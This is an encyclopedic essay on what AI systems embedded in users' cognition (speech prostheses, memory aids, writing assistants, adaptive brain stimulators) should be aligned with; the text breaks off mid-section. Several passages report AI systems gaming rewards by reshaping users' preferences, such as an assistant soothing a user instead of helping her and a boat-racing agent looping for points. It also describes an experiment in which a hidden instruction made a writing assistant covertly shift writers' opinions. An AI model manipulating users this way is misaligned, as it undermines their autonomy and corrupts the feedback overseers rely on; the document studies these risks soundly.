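# Alignment targets for AI systems embedded in their users' own cognition

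## Assistants that take part in their user's thinking

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people want them to, or as they ought to. This work needs an *alignment target*, which is what the system should serve, such as a user's instructions, intentions, preferences, considered judgement or interests. Most discussion of the target is about systems that are separate from their users, such as a program that books a flight. The user knows roughly what a good flight would be before the program books one, and can check the ticket against that.

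An *embedded system* here is an AI system that supplies part of its user's own perceiving, remembering, deciding or expressing as it happens. Such a system is meant to serve what its user wants, but it also helps to form those wants. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, observe that safety research has mostly assumed that human thought and the machine are separate, and has asked how to constrain the machine from outside. They conclude that alignment should concern the design of person and system as a single unit, though one can accept their observation without accepting this conclusion.

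### Three examples

A speech prosthesis produces words for someone who cannot move the muscles used in speech. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how devices that connect a brain to a computer usually work. Sensors record brain activity, and software removes noise and picks out the informative patterns. A program trained on earlier signals with known meanings translates the patterns into letters, words or commands. The user sees the result and learns from it to produce clearer signals. These devices are slow and often inaccurate, so researchers have begun to add large language models, which correct errors and complete sentences. The finished sentence then combines information from the user's brain recording with what the model learned from other people's sentences.

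Someone in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease might wear a memory aid, a small device that records appointments and conversations and brings some of them back at moments its software selects. It might remind the wearer of the name of the woman at the door or a promise to telephone a brother. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) discusses the work of José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, who call a system an "AI extender" when it is so tightly coupled to its user that removing it would also remove the ability it supports. Their candidates include watches and glasses.

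A familiar example is the writing assistant that suggests, in grey, an ending for a half-typed sentence, which the writer can accept with one keystroke. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" for this kind of writing, which lies somewhere between intended creation, which a person directs from within, and thinking done through external tools.

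The writing assistant, the communication prosthesis and the memory aid differ in how much the user can check. The writer reads a suggestion before accepting it. The prosthesis user can also read the sentence, but has to correct it through the same slow channel that produced it, and so may accept one that is only close to what they meant. The wearer of the memory aid can judge the reminders they receive, but has no way to judge what the aid leaves out.

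### What such a system could serve

The usual list of candidate targets comes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). To see how much these targets differ, suppose a tenant is using the writing assistant for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler.

| Target | The system does | The tenant's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the user tells it to do | Told to shorten the letter, the assistant shortens it, even if the boiler drops out |
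| Expressed intentions | what the user means by the instruction | It cuts the padding and keeps the boiler |
| Revealed preferences | what the user's behaviour shows that they prefer | It offers more of the apologetic phrases she has accepted before |
| Informed preferences | what the user would want if rational and informed | It offers the wording she would choose if she knew tenancy law |
| Interests | what is objectively best for the user | It offers whatever gets the heating back on, whether or not she likes the tone |
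| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | It supplies no false accusation, even one that would work |

Gabriel arrives at each candidate by finding a fault in an earlier one. Literal obedience leads to the problem King Midas had when he got exactly what he asked for. It also led a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game to go in circles collecting points and never finish the race. Serving the user's intentions fixes this, but people intend foolish and harmful things, and a fast system has to act where its user has not yet formed an intention. Gabriel mentions Michael Bratman's view that intentions are partial plans, which people fill in as they go. A writing assistant normally works with partial plans of this kind. The tenant intends to complain but has no intention yet about the second half of her sentence, and the assistant fills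 it in.

Revealed preferences are attractive because a machine can observe them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that developers rely heavily on preferences, for instance by giving people what their clicks suggest they want. Gabriel objects that any stretch of behaviour fits many different sets of preferences, that people choose things that harm them through ignorance or addiction, and that some want to harm others. Gabriel also argues, following the economist Amartya Sen, that preferences are *adaptive*, meaning that a person who has had few opportunities may come to terms with deprivation and want less. A tenant whose landlords have never repaired anything may ask for very little in her letters, and an assistant that learns from them will help her keep doing so.

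The problem of adaptive preferences deserves more weight for embedded systems than for AI in general, which was Gabriel's subject. In Sen's cases, people adapted their preferences to poverty or custom, but the user of an embedded assistant also adapts to the assistant.

The remaining candidates also have problems. On David Hume's view, a person with full information and sound reasoning could still have any goal, including a self-destructive one. Interests leave out what a person owes to others, since stealing may be in someone's interest. Aligning an assistant with values requires someone to choose which values, and Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. That proposal addresses how people can live together, but not what the assistant should do when the tenant disagrees with her earlier view a month later.

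### Whether the system is part of the mind

If an AI system is so closely integrated with its user that it counts as part of the user's mind, the question of what to align it with might not arise, just as nobody asks what a person's memory should be aligned with. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that equipment can be part of a mind. They began with the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit a slot. Rotating a shape 90 degrees with the button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. If the implant's rotation counts as thinking, they asked, what distinguishes it from rotation with the button, other than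 happening inside the skull?

In Clark and Chalmers' best-known case, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, also goes there after looking up the address in the notebook he always carries. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there instead. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

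Otto's notebook qualifies as part of his mind because he rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant, can get at its contents easily, and automatically endorses what he reads there. Clark and Chalmers are less sure about a further condition, that Otto consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past and that it is in the notebook for that reason. An AI memory aid could easily match paper for constancy, ease of access and trust. It does worse on past endorsement if its software selects and summarises, because the user may never have approved the summary. A writing assistant's suggestions are meant to be new, so the user cannot have approved them before. The more readily a user accepts what a system supplies, the stronger the case for counting the system as part of the user's mind, but the less likely the user is to notice a bias in it.

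The main objection to counting a tool as part of its user's mind is that a thing can be connected to a mind without being part of it. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa call the failure to make this distinction the coupling-constitution fallacy. A nerve cell, for example, acts on a muscle without being part of it. If connection were enough, a rock that someone always carried, used and trusted would be part of that person's memory. Adams and Aizawa argue that cognition is instead a particular kind of process, involving states that have meaning in themselves rather than by convention. On their account, the evidence is that such processes occur in brains and do not extend into notebooks.

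Adams and Maher (not the Adams of Adams and Aizawa), in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the central argument for the extended mind commits this fallacy, and Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the thesis. They have a point, at least about Otto. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of his mind because the entry explains his walk in the way a belief would, not merely because he is coupled to it. Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, and the dispute remains open.

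Generative AI adds a complication because something other than the person may start the search for information. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) raises this issue while asking whether a language model could itself be extended. The three linked one of OpenAI's models to a searchable store of 58 works by Clark, and an app fetched relevant passages and gave them to the model along with each question. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, whereas the model had no part in starting the search. The paper tentatively concludes that the model therefore did not qualify, though this is the lead author's view and the three do not all agree on how much the point matters. The same issue arises with the memory aid, since the person doesn't start that search either. The paper also considers a helper who looks things up for Otto, and allows that Otto's mind might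 still extend if the helper answered his requests or watched him closely enough to anticipate his needs.

Philosophers also use the phrase "embedded cognition" for the view that thinking depends on its surroundings but that those surroundings are not literally part of the mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* contrasts this with the view that they can be. The term "embedded system" takes neither side, and choosing an alignment target doesn't require it to. Adams and Aizawa accept that Otto and his notebook are coupled, but deny Clark and Chalmers's inference that the notebook is therefore part of his mind. A wrong entry sends Otto to 51st Street on either account. Unlike a person's own memory, a memory aid is designed by a company, which has to decide which reminders to send whether the aid is a tool or part of the wearer. If it is a tool, the company's product is changing the wishes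 by which the company measures its success. If it is part of the wearer, the company is deciding how part of a person will work.

Whether an assistant is part of its user's mind may affect how serious a mistake would be. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment could sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with their person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if a system only supports its user's reasoning from outside, anyone who disrupts it owes a justification in proportion to what is lost.

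### The loop, and the assumption it breaks

What all three examples share is a circle of cause and effect.

1. The system reads the user. The prosthesis records neural activity, the memory aid logs what its wearer says and does, and the writing assistant takes in half a sentence.
2. It supplies a thought or a state: some words, a reminder, or, in the case of a brain stimulator, a change of mood.
3. The user changes. The change may be as slight as having a particular ending in view, or as lasting as a new opinion.
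4. The changed user's behaviour becomes the evidence of what to serve. Acceptances, deletions and corrections go back into the system's picture of the user, and the next reading starts from there.

Some systems form a feedback loop with their users only through their makers. A prosthesis whose software stays fixed after calibration doesn't learn from the sentences its user leaves uncorrected. But its makers close the loop if they judge it by how many sentences users leave uncorrected and build the next version accordingly.

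Standard alignment methods do not account for this feedback loop. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that existing techniques represent what a person wants as a single static reward function, a fixed rule for scoring outcomes, and train the system to score well on it. If preferences do not change, each choice is another imperfect measurement of the same quantity, so more data improves the estimate. In the loop, more data also brings more of the system's own influence. Suppose the tenant accepted 60 per cent of the assistant's suggestions in January and accepts 80 per cent in June. The assistant may have learned how she writes, or she may have learned to write like the assistant, and the acceptance rate is the same in both cases. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude more generally that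 a standard of satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects its users from one that gains their agreement by shaping what they want.

Training can make matters worse because it may reward an assistant for shaping its user. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to look after it, because soothing her leads to higher satisfaction. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her at the start. This can happen without anyone designing it, because if later ratings determine the assistant's score, it can raise that score by changing the person who gives them.

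Preferences change even without AI, and Kanwal and Tran review a large body of psychology on this. People judge a treatment differently when they hear its survival rate instead of its death rate, and they come to value an option more after choosing it. The effect of choosing is most common where the original preference was weak or uncertain, as a writer's presumably is halfway through a sentence. The assumption that preferences are fixed was therefore never accurate, but it did less harm when the system took no part in the user's thinking and the user changed slowly for other reasons.

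Two proposals mostly preserve the idea that an assistant should satisfy its user's preferences. The first assumes that those preferences are stable and treats every apparent change as the user discovering what they are. The second aims at what the user would prefer with better information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that both can be built on existing methods but argues that they avoid the hard case, in which a person's informed preferences themselves change, by drift, by choice or through some transformation. Carroll and colleagues have compared formal definitions of alignment for that case, and philosophers have long disagreed about when a changed desire is still a person's own.

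Choosing another target from Gabriel's list helps less than one might expect. The tenant may type her instructions with the assistant's help, and its suggestions partly shape whether she settles on an angry letter or a meek one. What she would want if informed depends on the information, much of which the assistant may also supply. Her interests are the most stable target, since a heated flat is good for her however she comes to feel about asking for one. But a writing assistant that served only her interests would have to override her choices about her own letter, and a speech prosthesis built on the same principle would say things its user had not chosen to say.

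## What decoders, text predictors and self-adjusting stimulators optimise

A computer cannot calculate a user's considered judgement or interests, so engineers design a device to raise or lower some number instead, such as the probability of a sentence or the strength of a brain rhythm. They pick a number that they hope will track what the user wants. How well it does so differs a good deal between speech prostheses, writing assistants and brain stimulators.

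### From neural signal to sentence

A *decoder* is a program that turns recorded neural signals into an estimate of the words or movement a person intended. The most accurate speech decoders use small grids of electrodes that surgeons place in the part of the brain's motor cortex that controls speech. Illness or injury has made the user's speech unintelligible, but when they try to talk, the cells that would normally move the mouth and tongue still fire in patterns that differ from sound to sound.

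The decoder first converts these patterns into probabilities for phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, built a decoder that does this every 80 milliseconds, and found that it tended to confuse phonemes that the mouth forms in similar ways. Phonemes alone would therefore make a poor transcript. A language model supplies what is missing, in the form of a *language-model prior*: the probability a sentence has before the decoder takes the neural signal into account, learned from other text. The two kinds of evidence combine by Bayes' rule:

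P(w | x) ∝ P(x | w) × P(w)

Here w is a candidate sentence and x is the recorded signal. P(x | w) is how probable that signal would be if the person were attempting w, P(w) is the prior probability of w, and P(w | x) is the resulting probability that the person meant w. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so one multiplies P(x | w) by P(w) for each candidate and rescales the products to add up to 1.

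Suppose a man tries to say "bring me my bills", and the only other candidate is "bring me my pills". The sounds b and p need almost the same lip movement, so the signal favours "bills" by only 0.6 to 0.4. But the sentence with "pills" is nine times as common in the model's training text. Multiplying the signal and text probabilities gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "pills" and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for "bills". Rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of "pills" is 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86, so "pills" appears on the screen even though the man's brain activity favoured "bills". For "bills" to appear, the signal would have to favour it by more than nine to one.

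If this man really does ask for pills nine times as often as for bills, the decoder will produce the fewest wrong sentences in the long run by choosing the more probable one. But the prior comes largely from other people's sentences, and even a prior fitted to him would concentrate the errors on things he seldom says, including jokes, unusual requests and changes of mind. He may care about these more than about the routine sentences that the prior helps with. The usual measure of success, the share of words decoded correctly, gives them no extra weight.

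Progress by that measure has been fast. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* describes an earlier system that decoded 62 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000, and got 23.8 per cent of the decoded words wrong. The participant in the 2024 study was a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. On his second day with the device, it decoded 90.2 per cent of words correctly from a vocabulary of the same size, and the figure later rose to 97.5 per cent.

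In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed the same man at home for nearly two years. He used the prosthesis for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, held a full-time job with it, and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. He managed only six to seven words a minute through an expert interpreter or by typing with a head-controlled mouse. When he tried to say aloud sentences shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99 per cent of words right at about 31 words a minute. He came to prefer mouthing words silently, which tired him less. When he mouthed, accuracy was 96.5 per cent at about 50 words a minute.

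The device decoded his own sentences less accurately than those in the copying test. He rated 53.3 per cent as entirely correct at once, corrected another 12.9 per cent, and marked 26.1 per cent as mostly correct, which leaves about 8 per cent wrong. His sentences averaged about eleven words. If errors fell at random, an accuracy of 96.5 per cent per word would leave about 68 per cent of such sentences free of error, so the copying test seems to overstate how well the device decodes his own speech. Card and colleagues mention fatigue, topic and speaking rate among the influences on accuracy, and for much of the period he was using older versions of the software. The language model's prior may also have contributed, since sentences that researchers pick for a test are more likely than remarks to family to resemble the text the model learned from.

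The errors are often fluent. One sentence that he marked as mostly correct reads "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A decoder without a language model would have produced a string of wrong sounds, which anyone would recognise as a failure.

This prosthesis also learns from its user's ratings. The researchers retrained the decoder on prompted sentences and on his own sentences that he had confirmed as correct. If he meant "bills" but confirmed "pills", the next version would learn to produce "pills" from the brain activity that goes with "bills". They asked him to rate strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as an error, which protects the training data as long as he has the energy to be strict.

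### Words the user did not mean to say

Trying to speak is tiring for someone with paralysis, so decoding imagined speech is an attractive alternative. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from four people, including the man in the studies just described. Inner speech produced patterns in the motor cortex much like those of attempted speech, only weaker. In live tests, the decoder got 14 to 33 per cent of words wrong for three participants using a 50-word vocabulary, and 26 to 54 per cent wrong for the two who also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary. All three still preferred inner speech to attempted speech, because it took less effort and looked more natural to others.

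The same resemblance creates a risk, because a decoder trained only on attempted speech could pick up inner speech at better than chance. Kunz and colleagues then tested for uninstructed inner speech by asking two participants to count shapes of a given colour in a grid, without telling them to count in words. The decoded numbers rose as the counting went on. An ordinary language model gives "four" a high probability after "three" and could have produced a rising series from noise, so for this test the researchers substituted one that treated every number as independent of its neighbours.

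When the researchers asked participants to think of something such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced mostly gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. They chose not to publish the phrases because they could not tell whether any matched what a participant had been thinking.

They tried two safeguards. The first was to train the decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which kept private words out of the output in tests on recorded data, though they have not tried it live. The second made the system ignore inner speech until the user imagined a keyword that served as a password. In live tests with one participant, it detected the keyword with 98.75 per cent accuracy. The man with ALS had a simpler protection at home, a privacy mode that stopped the recording of data. All three protect speech that the user never meant to release, so they do not help the man who asks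 for his bills, because he does mean to speak.

### A copilot that guesses the goal

Scalp electrodes require no surgery but give a much noisier signal, so outside information is more valuable. In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) added a second program, a "copilot", to a decoder that reads movement commands from an electrode cap. In their main test, the user steered a cursor to one of eight targets around a circle and held it there for half a second.

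The copilot used the cursor's position and the decoded velocity to calculate a probability for each possible target. Each target attracted the cursor like an electric charge, with a strength proportional to its probability. The cursor's movement combined the user's command with the copilot's estimate. If the copilot assigned a probability of 0.7 to the top target and 0.2 to its neighbour, the cursor would bend towards the top target even while the decoded command pointed between them. The copilot learned this in simulation, where it was rewarded for movement towards the correct target and penalised for movement away from it.

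Three of the four participants had no motor impairment, and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) reports that the copilot raised the paralysed man's rate of hitting targets by a factor of 3.9. The earlier version shows that the copilot helped mainly with settling on a target. The median time spent settling after first touching the target fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05, while the time taken to reach it did not change significantly.

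In a second test, participants used a robotic arm to move four blocks to marked places on a table. UCLA Samueli, the researchers' engineering school, reports in *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) that the paralysed man finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it. In a version with one block at a time, he succeeded in 10 of 32 attempts with the copilot and in none of 32 without it.

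The arm closed on a block whenever it came within 2.54 centimetres of one, so proximity was used as a proxy for the user's intent to grasp. That works when the only reason to approach a block is to pick it up, but a user who wanted to pass over one block to reach another would have to steer around it. In some early trials the researchers added a condition based on the direction of movement, and the arm once took the wrong block and twice failed to put one down in the right place.

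The cursor copilot has a related limit, since it works from a fixed list of goals. A man who moves his cursor towards the "send" button and then hesitates has a goal that is not on the list. Lee and colleagues accept that for a task with no such list, such as free drawing, their system amounts to an ordinary decoder. Outside a laboratory, though, someone or something has to determine whether the current task has a list.

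One remedy is to help only in exceptional cases. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) describes a copilot that estimates the value of the user's action and its own without assuming a particular goal, and intervenes only when its own scores higher. This seems best suited to preventing mistakes that would be bad whatever the user wanted, such as steering a car into a wall. Users may welcome this restraint. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites an earlier finding that people preferred more control even though a highly autonomous system could do the task better than they could, a preference that a 3.9-fold gain in targets hit does not measure.

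### Whose act, and whose words

When the arm closes by itself on a block the man was steering towards, it is natural to say that he picked it up. It is less clear whether he also said "bring me my pills". Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, explain the difference by arguing that people moving an arm care most about the goal, and few mind what path a hand takes to a cup. Choosing the words is a large part of what a speaker is doing, so control over the process matters more in speech. Maslen and Rainey conclude that designers of speech prostheses may have to give up some of the speed of automation to leave users enough control over their own wording.

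Maslen and Rainey also separate responsibility from ownership. A person's responsibility for a sentence depends on their causal part in producing it, while a person owns a sentence if its content represents them well enough for them to endorse it. The two can diverge. The man did a good deal to cause "pills" to appear, but he would disown it. If the device had turned his clumsy attempt at a compliment into a graceful one, he might happily own the sentence even though its best words came from the model.

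This seems right about the compliment, but it makes ownership rather easy to establish when a system is good at producing sentences that people like. A user who endorses the words afterwards is content with them, but may not have been looking for them.

Rainey (2023), in *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices*, points out that a person's reasons for using a speech device in a certain way can differ from their reasons for saying something. A practised user might choose a short, ordinary sentence because it decodes reliably, even though they would have preferred a more unusual one. The decoder's output would count as correct, and no error rate could capture the loss, because the user never attempted the sentence they preferred.

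### Text predictors

A writing assistant works only from the words on the page. At its core is a language model initially trained to maximise the sum of log P(next word | preceding words) over a large body of text, which means making the words that actually came next as probable as possible. The model plays the same role as the prior in a speech decoder, except that there is no evidence from the writer's brain to weigh against it.

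For the tenant with the broken boiler, such a model might give "I would be grateful if you could" a probability of 0.30 and "The law requires you to" a probability of 0.02. The first phrase is the better guess at what an unknown person will type, but even perfectly calibrated probabilities don't measure whether gratitude is called for. A model that has read the tenant's earlier letters will predict her wording, including its meekness, more accurately.

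A company can also tune the product to increase how often users accept suggestions, perhaps weighting each acceptance by the typing it saves. Suppose a stock phrase of 20 characters has a 40 per cent chance of acceptance, and a specific demand of 60 characters has a 10 per cent chance. The stock phrase saves 8 characters on average and the demand saves 6, so the assistant shows the stock phrase. This calculation doesn't include how much more pleased the tenant might have been with the demand when she wanted it.

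Acceptance is ambiguous evidence too. She may press the key because the words are exactly what she meant to write, because they are close enough, or because it is late and she wants to finish. The log records the same keystroke each time, but not what she would have written without the suggestion.

A system trained on acceptance can improve its score by changing the writer, much as Alice's assistant could by soothing her. Suggestions can change people's opinions as well as their wording. A model that predicts text written without its help cannot improve its score this way, because the text already exists. This difference shrinks when developers train new models on text that people wrote with the help of old ones, because that text is partly the product of earlier predictions.

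### Stimulators that adjust themselves

*Deep brain stimulation* (DBS) is a treatment that passes electric current through electrodes implanted deep in the brain. It is adjustable and largely reversible. In conventional DBS, a clinician sets the current, which stays constant until the next adjustment. Adaptive DBS varies the current according to what the electrodes record.

For Parkinson's disease the usual signal is beta power, the strength of brain rhythms at roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second, which tends to be high when a patient is stiff and slow. A simple rule with two thresholds goes as follows. The clinician chooses a lower threshold L and an upper threshold U for beta power, and a minimum and maximum current. At regular intervals the device measures beta power, b, and sets the current, A:

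- if b > U, raise A by one step, but not above the maximum;
- if b < L, lower A by one step, but not below the minimum;
- otherwise, leave A as it is.

With limits of 2.0 and 3.0 milliamps and steps of 0.1, the current would rise from the minimum to the maximum in ten steps and stay there if a patient's beta power remained high. A single-threshold version raises the current when beta power is above the threshold and lowers it when beta power is below. Both versions work like a thermostat to hold the rhythm within a range, which benefits the patient to the extent that this range is good for them.

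The main test of this approach is ADAPT-PD, an international trial that compared both versions with constant stimulation. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review, concludes that the trial showed adaptive stimulation is feasible and safe for long-term use, and lists the trial's limits. The analysis left out about a third of the 68 people enrolled, because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signal was too poor. Only 30 tolerated both versions. Adaptive stimulation did better than constant stimulation in roughly 45 to 65 per cent of patients, depending on the version, and nobody can yet predict which patients will do better on it. Of the 68 enrolled, 43 chose to stay on adaptive stimulation for the extended follow-up.

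*Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* notes that the comparisons were also unblinded, so patients and clinicians knew which mode was running. The US Food and Drug Administration approved an adaptive system from the device maker Medtronic for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. The treatment is therefore on the market, though its rule suits only some patients.

A smaller study indicates that the biomarker can be a poor guide to what patients value. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* had eight patients rate themselves at home during two weeks of each stimulation mode. As a group, they reported significantly better overall well-being with adaptive stimulation, while the improvement in general movement fell just short of significance. Individually, only three improved significantly on both measures, yet six chose to keep adaptive stimulation.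 The patients knew which mode they were on, so hope may partly explain their choice, but they may also have noticed something that neither beta power nor a movement score captures.

A biomarker can be misleading in several ways. In the same study, electrical artifacts in the recording sometimes made the device adapt to something that was not a symptom. Beta power also falls when a person moves normally, so a low reading does not necessarily mean that the patient needs less current. And a patient's symptoms do not all respond together. The think tank's proceedings describe work on freezing of gait, in which a patient's feet suddenly seem stuck to the floor. Stimulation at 60 pulses a second eased the freezing but did nothing for tremor or slowness, whereas stimulation at 140 helped with gait and with the general motor score. A device that tracks one rhythm cannot weigh tremor against gait,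 and patients might differ on which matters more to them, as a watchmaker and a postman might.

It is harder to check that a stimulator is responding to the right signal in depression than in Parkinson's disease. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues reported on a woman whose severe depression had resisted other treatments. They found activity in her amygdala that rose with her symptoms, and programmed an implant to deliver a short burst of current to another region whenever that activity appeared. After this her depression lifted. The control loop is much like the one for Parkinson's disease, but a neurologist can see stiffness and tremor, whereas the evidence that a signal marks low mood comes largely from the patient's own reports, and the current changes that mood. If such a device responded to grief after a death as it does to depression, the patient might feel better and report that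 it was working well.

The alternative is to tune by the patient's preference. The patient tries two settings and says which was better, and a program uses many such comparisons to estimate a score s for each setting. A common model takes the probability of preferring setting 1 to setting 2 to be 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)), so equal scores give even odds and a large difference makes the choice nearly certain. The program chooses each new pair to make its estimates more precise.

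This lets the watchmaker and the postman end up with different settings, which a threshold on beta power can't do unless a clinician builds in their priorities. But nobody can answer questions every few seconds, so patients' preferences can set the limits and thresholds, while a biomarker still has to guide the adjustments between questions. Some effects also take days to appear, and patients are being stimulated at one of the settings while they compare them. Their wishes have sometimes changed with the stimulation, so what they prefer with the current on may differ from what they would prefer with it off.

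### Checking the reading

Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) argue that users of brain interfaces cannot directly observe or validate how a system interprets their neural signals, and they propose legal duties of loyalty and care partly for that reason. The argument is strongest for stimulators, which, unlike speech prostheses, do not show users a sentence they can agree or disagree with.

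The 2026 home study gives an idea of the time and effort needed to correct a decoded sentence. Words appeared about a fifth of a second after the man attempted them. When he finished a sentence, the software rescored all of it, which took a median of 1.8 seconds with the newest decoder and over 5 seconds for sentences of 20 words or more. He could begin a correction only after that, using eye movements or a cursor. He corrected about 23,600 sentences and left uncorrected about 48,000 that he rated as only mostly correct. Many of those were presumably good enough for the conversation he was having, but an observer who took every uncorrected sentence as what he meant would be wrong tens of thousands of times.

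Chen and colleagues, who favour giving language models a larger part in such devices, discuss the objection that this turns the user into a supervisor, who must watch constantly for plausible errors and may need several exchanges to correct one. They answer that a system can display its confidence and ask the user to confirm when confidence is low. That would help when the signal is merely weak, but not in the case of the bills, where the decoder was 86 per cent confident of the wrong sentence. A more useful display would separate the two sources, showing that the brain signal favoured one word and the language model the other.

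Researchers have trouble checking too. In the 2024 study, they could establish what the man had meant for 925 of 1,189 sentences from his conversations, or 77.8 per cent. They did this by asking him, examining the phoneme probabilities and considering the context. Asking him is the best of these methods. The language model had already used the same kind of evidence as context provides, so a wrong but plausible sentence could pass the context check too.

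All of this assumes that there was something definite to get right, which Maslen and Rainey doubt is always the case. People often begin to speak with what Maslen and Rainey call hazy intentions. A speaker may know that she wants to disagree, for example, but find the words only as she goes. She can usually tell whether she is happy with what came out, but she may be unable to tell whether it is what she meant, because she had no finished sentence in mind to compare it with.

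The difficulty is smaller for decoders of attempted speech, which read signals from the motor cortex as the person tries to form particular sounds. By then the person has mostly settled on the words. The difficulty grows when a system acts earlier. A prosthesis that completes sentences, a copilot that steers the cursor at the start of a movement and an assistant that offers the second half of a paragraph can all intervene before the user has made up their mind.

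The decoding formula doesn't allow for this, because it treats w as a fact about the user that the system has yet to discover. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.5 to a firm sentence and 0.5 to an apologetic one. The user may have chosen one, but the signal may be too noisy to show which, in which case better electrodes or more context would reveal the choice. The same probabilities could also mean that the user has not chosen, and then better electrodes would only record the indecision more clearly. In that second case, a system that displays the apologetic sentence is making a proposal, although its software treats the sentence as an estimate. If the tenant had not decided how firmly to complain when the grey words appeared, her acceptance cannot confirm that the assistant read her correctly, because she made the decision by accepting them.

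## How suggested text changes what its writer thinks

If the tenant accepts a suggested apologetic sentence, her letter to the landlord becomes milder, and she may also come to believe she has less to complain about. Researchers have tested for this change of mind by having people write with an assistant that favours one side of an issue and then asking for their opinion.

### A post about social media

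For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. They chose the topic because few people have entrenched views on it. A third of the participants wrote alone. The researchers randomly assigned each of the others an assistant set to argue either for social media or against it. Both versions were built on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI.

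The researchers steered the model toward one opinion without retraining it, by inserting a hidden instruction before the writer's text to explain why social media is good (or bad). The model's suggestions still tended to follow the writer's view when the writer argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before each writer's latest sentence. About a second and a half after a writer paused, a suggestion appeared in grey, and the writer could accept it word by word with the tab key.

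Another 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence. Participants who wrote alone argued that social media is bad in 38 per cent of their sentences and that it is good in 28 per cent. Those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as this control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

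Convenience explains part of this, since paid participants have a reason to finish quickly. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the assistants moved the average opinion in a post by 0.38 among people who finished within 160 seconds, and still moved it by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. On average, participants also wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole.

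In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. A randomly chosen user of the favourable assistant would hold a more favourable view than a randomly chosen member of the control group roughly 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The shift is small, but the task took about six minutes.

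Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with their assistant, 10 per cent thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. The researchers grouped people by asking them after the task what they had thought before it, but the assistants had shifted those answers too. This doesn't bias the main comparison, because participants were randomly assigned, but the experiment can't show which individuals changed their minds.

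### Opinions measured weeks earlier

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in the second of two experiments, which had 2,582 participants between them. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

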